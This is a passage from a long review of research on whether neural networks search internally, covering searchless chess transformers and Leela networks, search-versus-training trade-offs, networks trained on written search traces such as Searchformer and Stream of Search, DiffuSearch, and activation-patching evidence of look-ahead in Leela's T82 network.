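The best-known figure from this work is a rating of 2895 in blitz games on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. The transformer earned it in 174 games against humans only. Against an opposition made up almost entirely of bots, the same network was rated 2299. They offer three possible explanations for the difference:

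- People tend to resign lost positions, while bots play on and give the transformer more chances to spoil a win.
- Humans and bots on Lichess seldom play each other, so the two groups' ratings may not be comparable.
- The transformer makes occasional tactical mistakes, and bots may punish these more severely.

The first explanation involves the transformer's difficulty in finishing games. The training data gave every forced checkmate a value of 100%, whether it took two moves or ten. In a winning position, several moves could therefore share the top value, and the transformer might switch between plans without completing any. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all five appeared to be winning. The online games therefore included some external search, but only in positions the transformer had almost won.

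Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, think the evidence doesn't justify calling any searchless network a "grandmaster". Online ratings are well above over-the-board ratings for players of equal strength, and nobody has tested these networks in long games. Apart from online blitz, they found only one reported match against a person. In that match, reported in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), a Leela network won all five games against a player rated above 2100.

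### Stronger networks without search

Later networks reached higher ratings with much less computation. Monroe and Chalmers trained a Chessformer with about 240 million weights on Leela's self-play games. Its policy alone was rated 2347, on a scale that sets Ruoss and colleagues' largest transformer at 2299, and it used about a thirtieth of that transformer's computation per move. A newer version, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe in *Chessformer*, treats each square of the board as a token and adjusts its attention to the way chess pieces move. It reached 2374 with its policy and 2466 when it evaluated every position one ply ahead.

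In the same tests, an older Leela network of about the same size scored 2096 using its policy without search, 278 points below the Chessformer. When Monroe and colleagues put both networks into the full Leela program, the Chessformer's lead was a little over 100 points. The two figures come from different tests, but they suggest that search corrects many of the weaker network's mistakes.

Versions of Leela with Chessformer networks have beaten Stockfish in major computer tournaments. In April 2026, a rating list for full chess programs had Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). That list uses a different scale from the 2374 rating, so subtracting 2374 from Leela's rating would not show how much strength search adds.

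Miłosz and colleagues measured how far ahead a released Chessformer network could find forced checkmates using single forward passes. At every turn, the network had to choose a move that preserved the forced mate.

| Moves to checkmate | Plies | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 3 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 5 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 7 | 77.2% |
| 5 | 9 | 58.0% |

A 9-ply minimax search would find all of these mates. Small errors adding up over longer solutions explain only part of the network's decline. If the network missed about 1% of moves at each stage, as its result on two-move mates suggests, it would still solve about 95% of the five-move mates. So the first moves of long mates must be harder for it to find. A limited internal search would produce this decline, but so would heuristics, if the patterns that signal a long mate are rarer or more complicated.

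The decline is also gradual, unlike the sudden drop to chance in many of the star-graph experiments, perhaps because chess positions contain partial clues such as an exposed king.

Miłosz and colleagues also asked whether training a network to copy a search prepares it poorly for playing without one. PUCT keeps returning to every plausible move, so its visit counts are only a rough guide to the best move for a player that will not search. The training games were also played with search, so they contain different positions from those the network reaches alone. Miłosz and colleagues trained the network further on games it played against itself without search. The best version gained about 17 points, with a margin of error of 8, but they caution that part of this gain comes from picking the best of many runs. The further training lasted only about 2,000 steps, so it does not show how much a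 network could gain by learning without search from the start.

In a separate experiment, training the same network on puzzles alone raised its accuracy on a set of 100,000 puzzles from 93.9% to 96.8% but lowered its rating by 258 points. Puzzles usually have one winning move, and the player knows it exists, while most positions in a game offer no such move. Puzzle accuracy is therefore not a substitute for measuring playing strength, even though puzzles seem to demand the most calculation.

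### Endgames with known answers

Elo measures strength relative to other players, but endgame databases give the exact result of every move. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used these databases to test a strong and a weak Leela network on about 20.7 million positions with three or four pieces, including the kings. The strong network was the best of its series at the time, and the weak one had been updated only 60 times since starting from random play. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

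Added up over all the endgames, the mistakes were:

| Network | Policy alone | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2,062,448 (10%) | 171,949 (0.8%) |
| Strong | 47,586 (0.2%) | 714 (0.003%) |

Search cut the weak network's mistakes by a factor of 12 and the strong network's by a factor of 67. It helped the strong network more because MCTS depends on the network's outputs throughout the tree. Training could also largely replace search. The strong policy alone made fewer than a third as many mistakes as the weak network with search, although it did slightly worse in pawnless queen-against-rook endings.

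Haque and colleagues also sorted the queen-against-rook positions by depth, which for a winning position means the number of plies to checkmate with best play. Search corrected every policy mistake at shallow depths and all but a few at greater depths. Without search, the policy's mistakes were most frequent at depths with few positions in the database, and the other four-piece endings gave similar results.

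This is some evidence that the policy relied on familiar patterns, because a network that ran the same short search in every position should be reliable up to a certain depth, even in rare positions. But Haque and colleagues counted positions in the database and left counting them in Leela's training games to future work.

In a few positions, search replaced a correct move with a wrong one. In one of them, a pawn move wins and a king move only draws. The policy gave the pawn move a slightly higher probability (0.356 against 0.348), but the value network rated the position after the king move higher. The search chose the king move at 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations, and only settled on the pawn move after about 2,700. A small search can therefore make a good policy worse if the value estimates are wrong, and the same would be true of a small search inside a network.

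### Trading training for search

Haque and colleagues compared only two networks. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, studied the trade-off between training and search systematically by training AlphaZero programs on Hex, a game where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Each tenfold increase in training compute added about the same number of rating points. According to a summary in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), that number was the same for every board size.

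Jones also found that a program with less training could reach the same strength by searching more at each move, and that a simple formula described this trade-off. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which reuses the data, notes that the search during training was always 64 nodes, so the differences between search sizes came only from the search during play.

Jones had expected play to require much less computation than training, and was surprised that computation in one could so easily replace computation in the other. Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's moves in all of them. This is the distinction Beren draws between direct and amortized optimization. Jones cautions that the smooth relationship might be peculiar to Hex, which has very simple rules.

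On some tasks, extra training helps a policy much less than search does. In Crasmaru's factoring puzzles, the best policy network for 12×12 boards solved 8% of the puzzles on its own. With MCTS and 20,000 simulations per move, a network of the same type solved four of five puzzles. On 16×16 boards, search raised the result from about 5% to two of five. Samples of five puzzles are too small for reliable rates, but the contrast with chess makes sense. A chess network can learn patterns that apply to millions of positions, while knowing the factors of one large number helps very little in factoring another.

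### Minimax with a learned evaluation

AlphaZero's success made MCTS the standard search for programs with neural networks. Cohen-Solal (2020), in *Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge*, asked whether that success came from the learned networks rather than MCTS, and whether minimax would do as well with learned networks.

In *Minimax Strikes Back*, Cohen-Solal and Cazenave tested this by giving different search methods the same value networks for Hex. The opponent was MoHex 2.0, a former computer champion, and each search had 1.5 seconds per move. In the table, the "safe" version of unbounded minimax plays the move that the search selected most often, while the ordinary version plays the move with the highest value.

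| Search | Wins with network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded minimax, safe version | 39% | 55% | 37% |
| Alpha-beta with iterative deepening | 31% | 43% | 28% |
| MCTS with c = 0 | 34% | 46% | 25% |
| MCTS with c = 10 | 9% | 26% | 18% |

Unbounded minimax did best with all three networks. MCTS mostly got worse as the exploration constant c increased, and it was usually at or near its best with no exploration bonus. The same happened with networks from Polygames, an AlphaZero-style program. With 1,600 simulations per move, a version with c = 0 won 65% of games against one with c = 1. The exploration term in UCT protects against noisy early results, and a trained value network is much less noisy than a random playout.

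The MCTS in these Hex tests used no policy network, so the table does not compare minimax with AlphaZero's full method. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave also played unbounded minimax against the complete Polygames program, which uses PUCT and whose networks had finished first or second in a 2020 tournament. With 1.5 seconds per move, minimax won 66% of the games at Breakthrough, in which pawn-like pieces race across the board, and 97% at ordinary Othello. With 15 seconds, it won 35% at Breakthrough and 71% at Othello. The two sides used different networks in these matches, so the results reflect training as well as search.

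Later programs support the case for minimax. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave report in *Minibal* that Athénan, which uses unbounded minimax and needs no policy network, has won many gold medals at the Computer Olympiad. MCTS is therefore only one of the forms of internal search worth looking for. A network with accurate values might do well by extending one or two promising lines, without anything resembling visit counts or an exploration bonus.

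### What a rating can show about internal search

Ruoss and colleagues' transformer resembles the chess-playing DQN that Hubinger and colleagues expected to need something like an internal tree search, although the transformer learned from Stockfish's values instead of from its own games. It plays well, but its rating doesn't show whether it searches internally.

Ruoss and colleagues conclude that training can distil an approximation of Stockfish's search algorithm into a transformer. Their results support this in the sense that the network approximates the values the algorithm produces, but they do not show that it follows similar steps. The training data contained no record of Stockfish's search, and training rewarded any method that gave the right values.

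The gain from adding external search is also a poor test of whether a network searches internally. Leela's policy gained 566 points from MCTS, but a network that already searched two plies internally would gain too, since 400 simulations can search much deeper. A lack of gain would be equally ambiguous, because a network that had learned the binary rule for Nim would play perfectly without searching, and external search could not improve it.

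Systems with nearly equal ratings can choose moves in very different ways. AlphaZero with 400 simulations was rated 2470, and the Chessformer that looks one ply ahead was rated 2466 on a scale tied to the same transformer. AlphaZero builds a tree many plies deep, while this Chessformer only compares the positions after each legal move. Anyone can see this difference in the code around the networks, but no one could detect a difference inside the networks from the ratings alone.

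Ratings do limit the possible explanations. A network at this level must rely on something much better than a table of known positions, and it must produce its answer in a fixed number of layers. Its mistakes narrow the possibilities a little further. Errors that depend on how rare a position is suggest heuristics, while errors that begin at a certain depth suggest a limited search. But chess positions that require deep search are often rare too, so telling the two explanations apart takes a specially designed set of positions or an examination of the network's activations.

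## Networks trained to imitate or write out a search

The chess networks in the previous section learned only from the results of a search. Other researchers have built the steps of a search into a network's architecture or trained a network on a record of those steps. Their experiments show how much of a search a network can learn with this help.

### Search built into the architecture

Value iteration is a planning method that works out how good every state is through repeated updates. Each round scores every action in a state by adding its immediate reward to the current value of the state it leads to, and the highest score becomes the state's new value. Suppose a maze has a goal worth 10 and each step subtracts 1. The squares next to the goal get the value 9 in the first round, the squares two steps away get 8 in the second, and so on. In 2016, Aviv Tamar and colleagues built this update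 into the layers of a "value iteration network". Training sets the rewards and the effects of actions, while the designers choose the number of rounds, which limits how far ahead the network can plan.

Arthur Guez and colleagues took a similar approach to MCTS in 2018 with MCTSnets. The order of the search steps is fixed, but training determines what the network stores at each node, how it combines results on the way back to the root, and which branch it visits next. In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) object that the search procedure is still hard-coded, which makes training computationally intensive and limits the network to searches of about 500 steps.

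Both designs show that training can supply the judgements a search needs. Because the search exists before training starts, they can't show whether training would also build the search.

### Searchformer

Lehnert and colleagues put the search in the training data instead and used a fairly standard transformer. They started with A*, which keeps a list of places it could visit next and always picks the one with the lowest sum of distance so far and estimated distance remaining. Their program wrote a line of text with both numbers whenever A* added a place to the list or visited one. In a 3×3 maze with the goal three steps away, the start has a distance of 0 and an estimate of 3. The next square has a distance of 1 and an estimate of 2. Two squares then tie with a distance of 2 and an estimate of 1, so A* picks one of them and reaches the goal from there. The text ends with the finished path.

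Some models learned to write the trace of A*'s search and then the path, while others learned to write only the path. In mazes, the trace-writing models did much better when training data was scarce. With 100,000 training examples or fewer, a trace-writing model with 15 million weights beat a path-only model with 175 million. When A* broke ties in a fixed way, so that each maze had only one correct trace, the trace-writing models reproduced the whole text, thousands of tokens long, without a wrong token in more than 90% of new mazes.

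The differences were smaller on 200 new Sokoban puzzles:

| What the model writes | Weights | Solved | Solved optimally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 45 million | 90.3% | 86.8% |
| A* trace, then solution | 45 million | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| Shortened trace, then solution (Searchformer) | 45 million | 95.5% | 93.7% |
| Solution only | 175 million | 95.7% | 90.0% |
| A* trace, then solution | 175 million | 95.2% | 93.2% |
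| Solution only | 757 million | 96.5% | 92.2% |

A difference of one percentage point is only two puzzles, and the largest solution-only model solved the most puzzles. The search traces mainly helped smaller models find optimal solutions. Solution-only models did well without writing out a search, but as with chess ratings, we can't tell how from their scores.

To produce Searchformer, Lehnert and colleagues had the 45-million-weight model write 32 traces for each training puzzle. If the shortest one ended in an optimal solution and was shorter than the original trace, it replaced the original in the training data. They then trained the model further on the new data, and repeated the process for three rounds in total. On the puzzles it solved optimally, the final model's traces were 26.8% shorter on average than those of A*.

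Searchformer takes fewer search steps than A*, the algorithm it learned from, but it does not use less computation. Each step in its trace takes several tokens, and each token requires a pass through millions of weights, while a step of A* needs only a little arithmetic. A* also always finds an optimal solution if its distance estimate never exceeds the true distance. Searchformer has no such guarantee and failed to find an optimal solution in about 6% of puzzles.

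Lehnert and colleagues warn that when a network writes out its search, the length of the trace may still grow exponentially with the length of the solution. Their training sequences were already much longer than those used for language models such as Llama 2.

### Learning from failed attempts

A* traces include dead ends, but every trace eventually reaches the goal. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, also trained a model on searches that failed. Their task was Countdown, a game in which the player combines a set of numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives a small example in the same format, with the goal of making 10 from 2, 3 and 5, using each number once. The search first tries 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves 3 and 10. These give 13 or 7, so it goes back to the start. It then tries 2 × 3 = 6,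 which leaves 5 and 6 and leads to 11 or 1. The third attempt, 2 + 3 = 5, leaves two fives, which add up to 10. The training text contains all these steps, including the returns to the start.

Gandhi and colleagues used problems in which four numbers must be combined by arithmetic to reach a target. There are 24 possible first steps (six pairs of numbers and four operations), then 12 second steps and 4 third steps, so a complete search covers only 1,152 sequences. They generated 500,000 searches with 12 strategies that skip some of these sequences, and only 57% of the searches reached the target. A transformer with 250 million weights trained on these searches solved 51% of new problems. The same transformer trained only on correct solutions to all 500,000 problems solved 26%.

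The first model had fewer correct examples to learn from, but it could try many lines in a single answer, while the second had to commit to one. The comparison shows that being able to go back helps, but not that training on mistakes improves the model's judgement of any single step.

The model had to predict the result of each step without a program to do the arithmetic, and it made about two arithmetic errors per search. Gandhi and colleagues also left the strategies' evaluations out of the training text, so a trace shows which options the search tried but not how promising they seemed. The model therefore has to do any such evaluation in its forward passes, which the trace doesn't show.

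Further training that rewarded correct answers raised accuracy by 5 or 6 percentage points, depending on the method. The improved models solved about 36% of a set of problems that the strategies had failed on when Gandhi and colleagues made the dataset, and about 4% of a harder set that none of the 12 strategies could solve. Gandhi and colleagues think the models may have discovered new strategies, and one model did visit states that matched the taught strategies less closely than before. But a program that checked all 1,152 lines would solve every solvable problem in both sets, so the models got better at choosing which lines to skip.

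Later work changes what the written search contains. In *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024), a program replaces one node of a model's written search with a correct intermediate result, deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. *Transformers in the Dark* (2026) trains small transformers on searches of unfamiliar trees, and lists every unvisited state at each step. This makes the task easier because the text stores information that an MCTS program would keep in its tree, so the model doesn't have to work out from earlier steps which options remain.

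### Whether the model uses the search it writes

A model could write a convincing search but choose its answer in some other way. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics* with mazes on a 30×30 grid. They trained transformers with 500 million weights from scratch on A* traces, then trained others on swapped traces, pairing each maze and its correct path with the trace from a different maze.

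The models trained on swapped traces did about as well as those trained on correct ones, and often better on types of maze not in the training data. The models trained on correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid search and still gave a correct path. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct paths, raised accuracy without consistently making the traces more valid. The length of a trace was largely unrelated to how much computation the maze required.

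*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) reports that accuracy stays high when all the traces are correct or all are swapped, and dips only when the training data mixes correct and swapped traces. The extra tokens may help by giving the model more serial computation before it answers, regardless of their content. Earlier research cited by Schultz and colleagues found that meaningless filler tokens can improve a language model's answers on some problems.

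These results weaken the case that Searchformer uses the search it writes to find its solutions. Its predecessors in the maze experiments reproduced A* exactly in most cases, so they had learned to carry out the algorithm in text. But a correct trace followed by a correct path does not prove that the path came from the trace. A better test would be to change one step of the trace and check whether the path changes accordingly.

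### One chess model with two kinds of search

Schultz and colleagues compared external and written search using the same model, which they call the multi-action-value model (MAV). It has 2.7 billion weights and learned entirely from text to play chess, Connect Four, Hex and a chess variant with shuffled starting positions. Its chess data consisted of 3.1 billion positions with 54.3 billion move values from Stockfish.

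Given a position, MAV writes a list of legal moves with a value for each and then names the best, so it generates, evaluates and selects candidates even without an added search. In this mode it was rated 2923 at chess, almost the same as the searchless transformer of Ruoss and colleagues, which scored 2926 on the same scale. MAV can also write the position that results from a given move. It did this correctly in at least 99.6% of tests, even on randomly generated boards that would never occur in a real game.

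With external MCTS, MAV's strength grew steadily with the number of simulations, each of which called the model at most once:

| Simulations | Elo | Gain over no search | Time per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2988 | 65 | 40 seconds |
| 250 | 3088 | 165 | 114 seconds |
| 500 | 3131 | 208 | 187 seconds |
| 1,000 | 3157 | 234 | 378 seconds |
| 2,000 | 3209 | 286 | 729 seconds |

From 100 to 2,000 simulations, each doubling added about 50 rating points on average. Schultz and colleagues caution that these ratings are tied to a list for fast games, and that the program, at 12 minutes per move, was too slow to play such games.

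When MAV writes out a search, the user sets the breadth and depth of the minimax tree in the prompt. In one example, MAV first rates Black's top three moves at 0.55 for a queen move to d6, 0.52 for a queen capture on g6 and 0.50 for a rook move to e2. Without search, it would play the queen to d6. It then writes out the position after each move and evaluates White's replies. White's best reply is worth 0.34 to White after the capture and 0.50 after either of the other moves. Subtracting these from 1 gives Black 0.66 for the capture and 0.50 for the others, so the model switches to the capture, the only winning move.

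The text of this example contains all five operations in the right order. The model produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions. However, as the swapped A* traces show, a well-formed tree does not prove that the model's final choice depends on it.

The written search also became stronger as its trees grew, but the gains were smaller. Schultz and colleagues report them only in a chart that runs from 2870 to 2930, so the improvement was probably no more than about 60 points. Without search, MAV's rating rose 48 points, from 2875 to 2923, when it scored each move by averaging over all possible values instead of using the most likely one.

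The two methods evaluated very different numbers of positions. The largest written tree tested had up to four moves per node and extended two plies beyond the first evaluation, so it contained at most 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 evaluated positions, while MCTS used between about 100 and 2,000. The games also ended differently, because Schultz and colleagues stopped the written-search games once one side had a decisive advantage. The results show that external search is easier to scale, because it can keep adding simulations while a written tree has to fit into the model's context. Given the differences in evaluations and game endings, they don't show that external search makes better use of each evaluation.

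### DiffuSearch

Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, trained a chess network called DiffuSearch to predict several future moves and positions together. DiffuSearch is a diffusion model, which learns to restore partly destroyed data. The training program hides parts of a sequence containing the next move, the resulting position, the opponent's reply and so on, and the network fills them in. The correct sequence is the line Stockfish would choose for both sides.

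To choose a move, the program gives the network the current position with all future moves and positions hidden. The network fills them all in at once, then the program hides the predictions the network was least confident about and has it fill them in again. The program runs 20 rounds by default and plays the first move of the final version. The network's attention works in both directions, so a predicted later position can affect its choice of the first move, whereas a language model that writes from left to right has to choose that move before it writes the rest.

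The network was small, with 8 layers and 7 million weights. Ye and colleagues compared it with other networks of the same design trained on the same sets of games.

| Player | Elo, 10,000 games | Elo, 100,000 games | Puzzles solved, 100,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy without search | 1075 | 1467 | 20.8% |
| Policy and value network with 100 MCTS simulations | 1186 | 1469 | 20.7% |
| Network that values each legal move | 1294 | 1521 | 24.3% |
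| DiffuSearch | 1728 | 1995 | 58.5% |

With the smaller training set, DiffuSearch was 653 points above the policy alone and 542 points above the policy with MCTS. It chose Stockfish's move in 41% of positions, compared with 22% for the policy alone and 27% for the policy with MCTS.

DiffuSearch's margin over MCTS is weak evidence about MCTS in general, because the search relied on a weak value network, with a rating of 1078 on its own, and a search based on poor values achieves little. With the larger training set, search added only 2 points to the policy, far less than it added to AlphaZero's. MCTS stopped improving after 50 simulations, which Ye and colleagues attribute to accumulated errors in the value network. The training data was also small by the standards of chess networks.

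Ye and colleagues describe DiffuSearch as performing "implicit search". It meets some of the five operations much better than others:

| Operation | What DiffuSearch does |
|---|---|
| Generate candidates | Fills in one line of play and revises it, without keeping alternatives side by side |
| Predict their consequences | Writes the future positions, with accuracy falling further ahead |
| Evaluate the results | Has no separate evaluation; depends on how probable the whole line seems |
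| Pass the values back | Lets later moves and positions influence the first move through attention, but passes back no values |
| Select | Plays the first move of the final line |

The second operation is well supported. The first predicted position was almost always correct, and about half of the moves predicted three plies after the first were legal, compared with 1.6% for random guesses. But the network follows a single line, so its behaviour is closer to look-ahead than to search. A network might still compare alternatives within its layers while filling in the line, but the output alone cannot show this. DiffuSearch also isn't a clear case of internal search, because its future moves and positions are tokens that the program reads between passes, hiding some of them again.

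An experiment by Ye and colleagues casts doubt on how much look-ahead contributes. They trained the network on futures in which Stockfish chose only the first move, later moves were random, and the positions followed correctly from the moves. The network chose Stockfish's move 39.5% of the time, compared with 41.3% when Stockfish supplied the whole future and 22.1% for the policy trained without futures. Training on random moves with random positions gave almost no benefit (22.7%). About 90% of the gain therefore came without any information about good play after the first move. Learning how moves change the board seems to have helped the network understand the current position, whether or not it used the predicted line to choose its move.

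The form of training also mattered. A left-to-right transformer trained on the same futures reached only 27.4%, and DiffuSearch fell to 15.1% when it predicted future moves without positions. Adding values to the predicted future did not improve on 41.3%, perhaps because the training data contained only the best line, without worse alternatives for comparison.

### From taught search to ordinary training

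These experiments make it more plausible that a trained network could contain some kind of search. Transformers can learn to predict the results of moves reliably, which is an essential part of searching, and they can carry out long algorithms when they can write out the steps. But the training data removed most of the difficulty of learning this through ordinary training. Each token of an A* trace provides feedback on the network's next step, so the network can learn one operation at a time, whereas a network trained only to give the best move gets no feedback on the intermediate steps.

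In the star-graph experiments by Xu and colleagues, language models could solve graphs with far longer branches once they had learned to write the intermediate steps. Success with written steps is therefore weak evidence about what a model can do in a single forward pass.

The outcome-based training in Stream of Search is closer to the ordinary case, since it rewarded correct answers without specifying the steps. It changed which lines the model explored and made its searches more efficient. But the model could already search when this stage began, so the experiment shows that rewards can improve an existing search but doesn't show whether they can create one.

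A designer who teaches a network to search also needs a program that already does it. Schultz and colleagues and Ye and colleagues both list their dependence on Stockfish or similar programs as a limitation. Ordinary text is less helpful because, as Gandhi and colleagues argue, it mostly records the results of decisions and leaves out the failed attempts. A chess network trained on moves and values has no written search to copy, so training would have to produce any search inside it without examples.

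## What has been found inside chess networks

Researchers cannot tell from playing strength alone whether a chess network runs a short internal search or relies on a large stock of patterns, so they have also examined the activations of these networks. The most detailed work concerns T82, a version of Leela Chess Zero. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) presented evidence that T82 represents future moves and that its choice of the present move depends on these representations. They studied the network alone, with one forward pass per position and no MCTS.

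### One token per square

T82 is a transformer with 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, and roughly 100 million weights. Some other Leela networks are convolutional, like AlphaZero's, so each layer combines information from neighbouring squares. Jenner and colleagues also used a tiny convolutional network to help choose their puzzles.

T82 treats each of the 64 squares of the board as a token and keeps a separate set of activations for it. Each layer has 24 attention heads that run in parallel. In every head, each square can read from all 64 squares, which makes 64 × 64 = 4,096 links. The network recomputes the strength of each link for every board position.

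The last step of the network scores a move using only the activations of the square where the piece starts and the square where it lands. Information about moving a knight to g6 must therefore reach one of these squares by the final layer. Jenner and colleagues guessed that T82 also stores future moves on the squares they involve. This gave them a few specific squares to examine, whereas a network could in principle spread a future move over the whole board in an unrecognisable form.

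Leela normally receives the last eight positions of the game. Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned T82 to play equally well from the current position alone, so that they could alter a position without inventing a history for it.

### Choosing positions that need look-ahead

They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a recorded best line for both sides. Like most papers in this area, theirs counts every ply as a move, so the first and third moves belong to the player solving the puzzle and the second is the opponent's reply.

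They kept a puzzle only if it passed three tests:

- The tiny network, with 390,000 weights, gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at most 10%.
- T82 gave each of the solver's moves at least 50%.
- The tiny network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so the reply was easy to predict.

About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set, remained after filtering. In a forum post that shares the paper's title, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner recalls that the early results were noisy, probably because simple pattern matching could solve many of the puzzles, and that the filter made them much clearer. The filter also limits the conclusions to difficult tactical positions that T82 gets right, among which sacrifices are especially common. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared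 with 47% before filtering.

In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, which opens the h-file, and White then moves a rook from d4 to h4 with checkmate. The knight move only makes sense because of the rook move. If T82 looks ahead, its activations at h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though that move doesn't involve h4.

### Activation patching

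Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching, a causal intervention. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered position in which the original solution no longer worked. They then reran it on the puzzle, replacing the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered position. If the probability of the correct move fell, the replaced activations had carried information that the choice depended on.

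The choice of alteration matters because adding an enemy pawn that attacks g6 would change the best move for an obvious reason. A program tried adding a pawn, removing one or moving another piece. It kept only changes that brought T82's probability for the solution below 10% while hardly affecting the tiny network. In the example, the altered square is h6.

Patching h6 had the largest effect in early layers, as expected, because the two inputs differ only there. In late layers, the largest effect came from patching g6, which the last step reads to score the knight move. In the middle layers, h4 became important, which neither the input nor the last step explains.

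The other puzzles followed the same pattern on average. Jenner and colleagues measured the effect in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct move. Patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the 61 squares not already singled out in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

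The opponent's reply had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation. They also point out that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look any worse, so this kind of test could miss any use T82 makes of it. Still, minimax depends on the opponent's replies, and these experiments provide little evidence that T82 uses them.

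### From the third move back to the first

Information at h4 can affect the knight move only if it reaches one of the squares that the last step reads. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each attention head in turn and found that one head in layer 12, L12H12, mattered far more than any other. In 29.8% of puzzles, its strongest link carried information from the third move's landing square to the first move's landing square, which in the example means from h4 to g6.

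Setting this single link to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Cutting the other 4,095 links in the head together had a much smaller effect. The network has about 1.5 million attention links, so such a large effect from one of them is hard to dismiss as general damage.

Other heads seem to compute what a piece could do after a future move. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose links resemble the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In puzzles with longer solutions, they blocked information from leaving the third move's landing square through the heads for the piece that moved there. If the third move put a rook on h4, for example, the rook heads could no longer carry information from h4 to other squares. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for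 other pieces had little effect.

Finally, a probe was trained to find the third move's landing square from T82's activations, given the landing square of the first. It was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights. A second probe then predicted where the piece would start. The probes show that the information is present in the activations, and the experiments with patching and cutting links show that T82 uses it.

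All these effects were weaker when the first two moves landed on different squares. In those puzzles, cutting the link from the third move to the first even had less effect than cutting the rest of L12H12. Part of what Jenner and colleagues found may therefore be specific to sacrifices.

### Longer lines and alternative lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same methods to longer lines in the same network and reported that it considers up to seven moves, counting the one about to be played. The seventh move is therefore six plies ahead. The evidence gets weaker with distance, and probes for the seventh move had low accuracy, though still better than probes on a random network.

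Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square and found large differences in the effect of the fifth move's landing square. The effect was strong when the solver sacrificed a piece on each of the first two turns and then moved to a different square, but there was almost none when the fifth move captured a piece that the opponent had just moved. L12H12 mattered more in puzzles that ended in checkmate, while another head in the same layer, L12H17, mattered more in long puzzles that did not end in checkmate.

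L12H12 also responded to the same arrangement of squares at different points in a line. When a sacrifice and capture came before the third, fifth or seventh move, it tended to carry information from that move's square back to the first move's square. This suggests that T82 has a partly reusable mechanism and has not learned every line separately. But the mechanism depends more heavily on whether two moves share a square than a general look-ahead procedure would.

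Jenner and colleagues studied only one line of play at a time, so they could not test whether T82 compares alternatives. Cruz selected 609 puzzles in which T82 gave each of two good first moves a probability of about one half. The two lines starting with these moves had separate landing squares for their first and third moves. Patching the third move's square in one line often made T82 more likely to choose the other line. In some of these puzzles, L12H12 carried information back along both lines separately.

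This is the best evidence so far that T82 can hold more than one line in a single pass. But the probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 100%, so lowering one move's probability raises the others. Two independently recognised tactics would therefore produce the same result. The experiment shows that each first move gets support from its own continuation, but not that T82 assigns values to the two lines and compares them. Cruz concludes that the evidence cannot settle whether T82 is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

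### The multi-move pattern objection

A commenter on Jenner's post had raised this possibility in 2024, suggesting that T82 recognises patterns spanning several moves. A network might learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. With more examples, it would learn further conditions, such as which squares must be free.

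Such a pattern could explain much of the evidence. It would depend on the rook being able to reach h4, so activations there would matter, and an attention head would have to carry the information to g6. A look-ahead algorithm should generalise better, since it should also work in unfamiliar positions, while patterns need many similar examples.

The commenter tested this later that year on problems composed by chess enthusiasts, which differ from the positions in ordinary games. They selected 1,895 problems, each with exactly one winning move, from a set of almost 194,000. They also checked T82's value output, because a network that finds the first move by finding the checkmate should also estimate a high chance of winning.

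Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the problems, but its estimated chance of winning did not jump as expected. In problems with a forced checkmate, the estimate averaged about 40% when Leela found the move and about 30% when it didn't. The estimate did not fall as the mates got longer. When White had far fewer pieces, the estimate dropped almost to zero, even in problems where Leela had found the winning move. The commenter concluded that deliberate calculation contributes little to Leela's strength, but could not rule out that it sometimes helps.

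Leela also solved the longer mates more often than the shorter ones, the opposite of what a limited search would produce. But the commenter suspected that composers give short problems more surprising first moves, which would make length a poor measure of difficulty. Miłosz and colleagues required a Chessformer to find every move of a mate, and its success fell steadily as the mates got longer.

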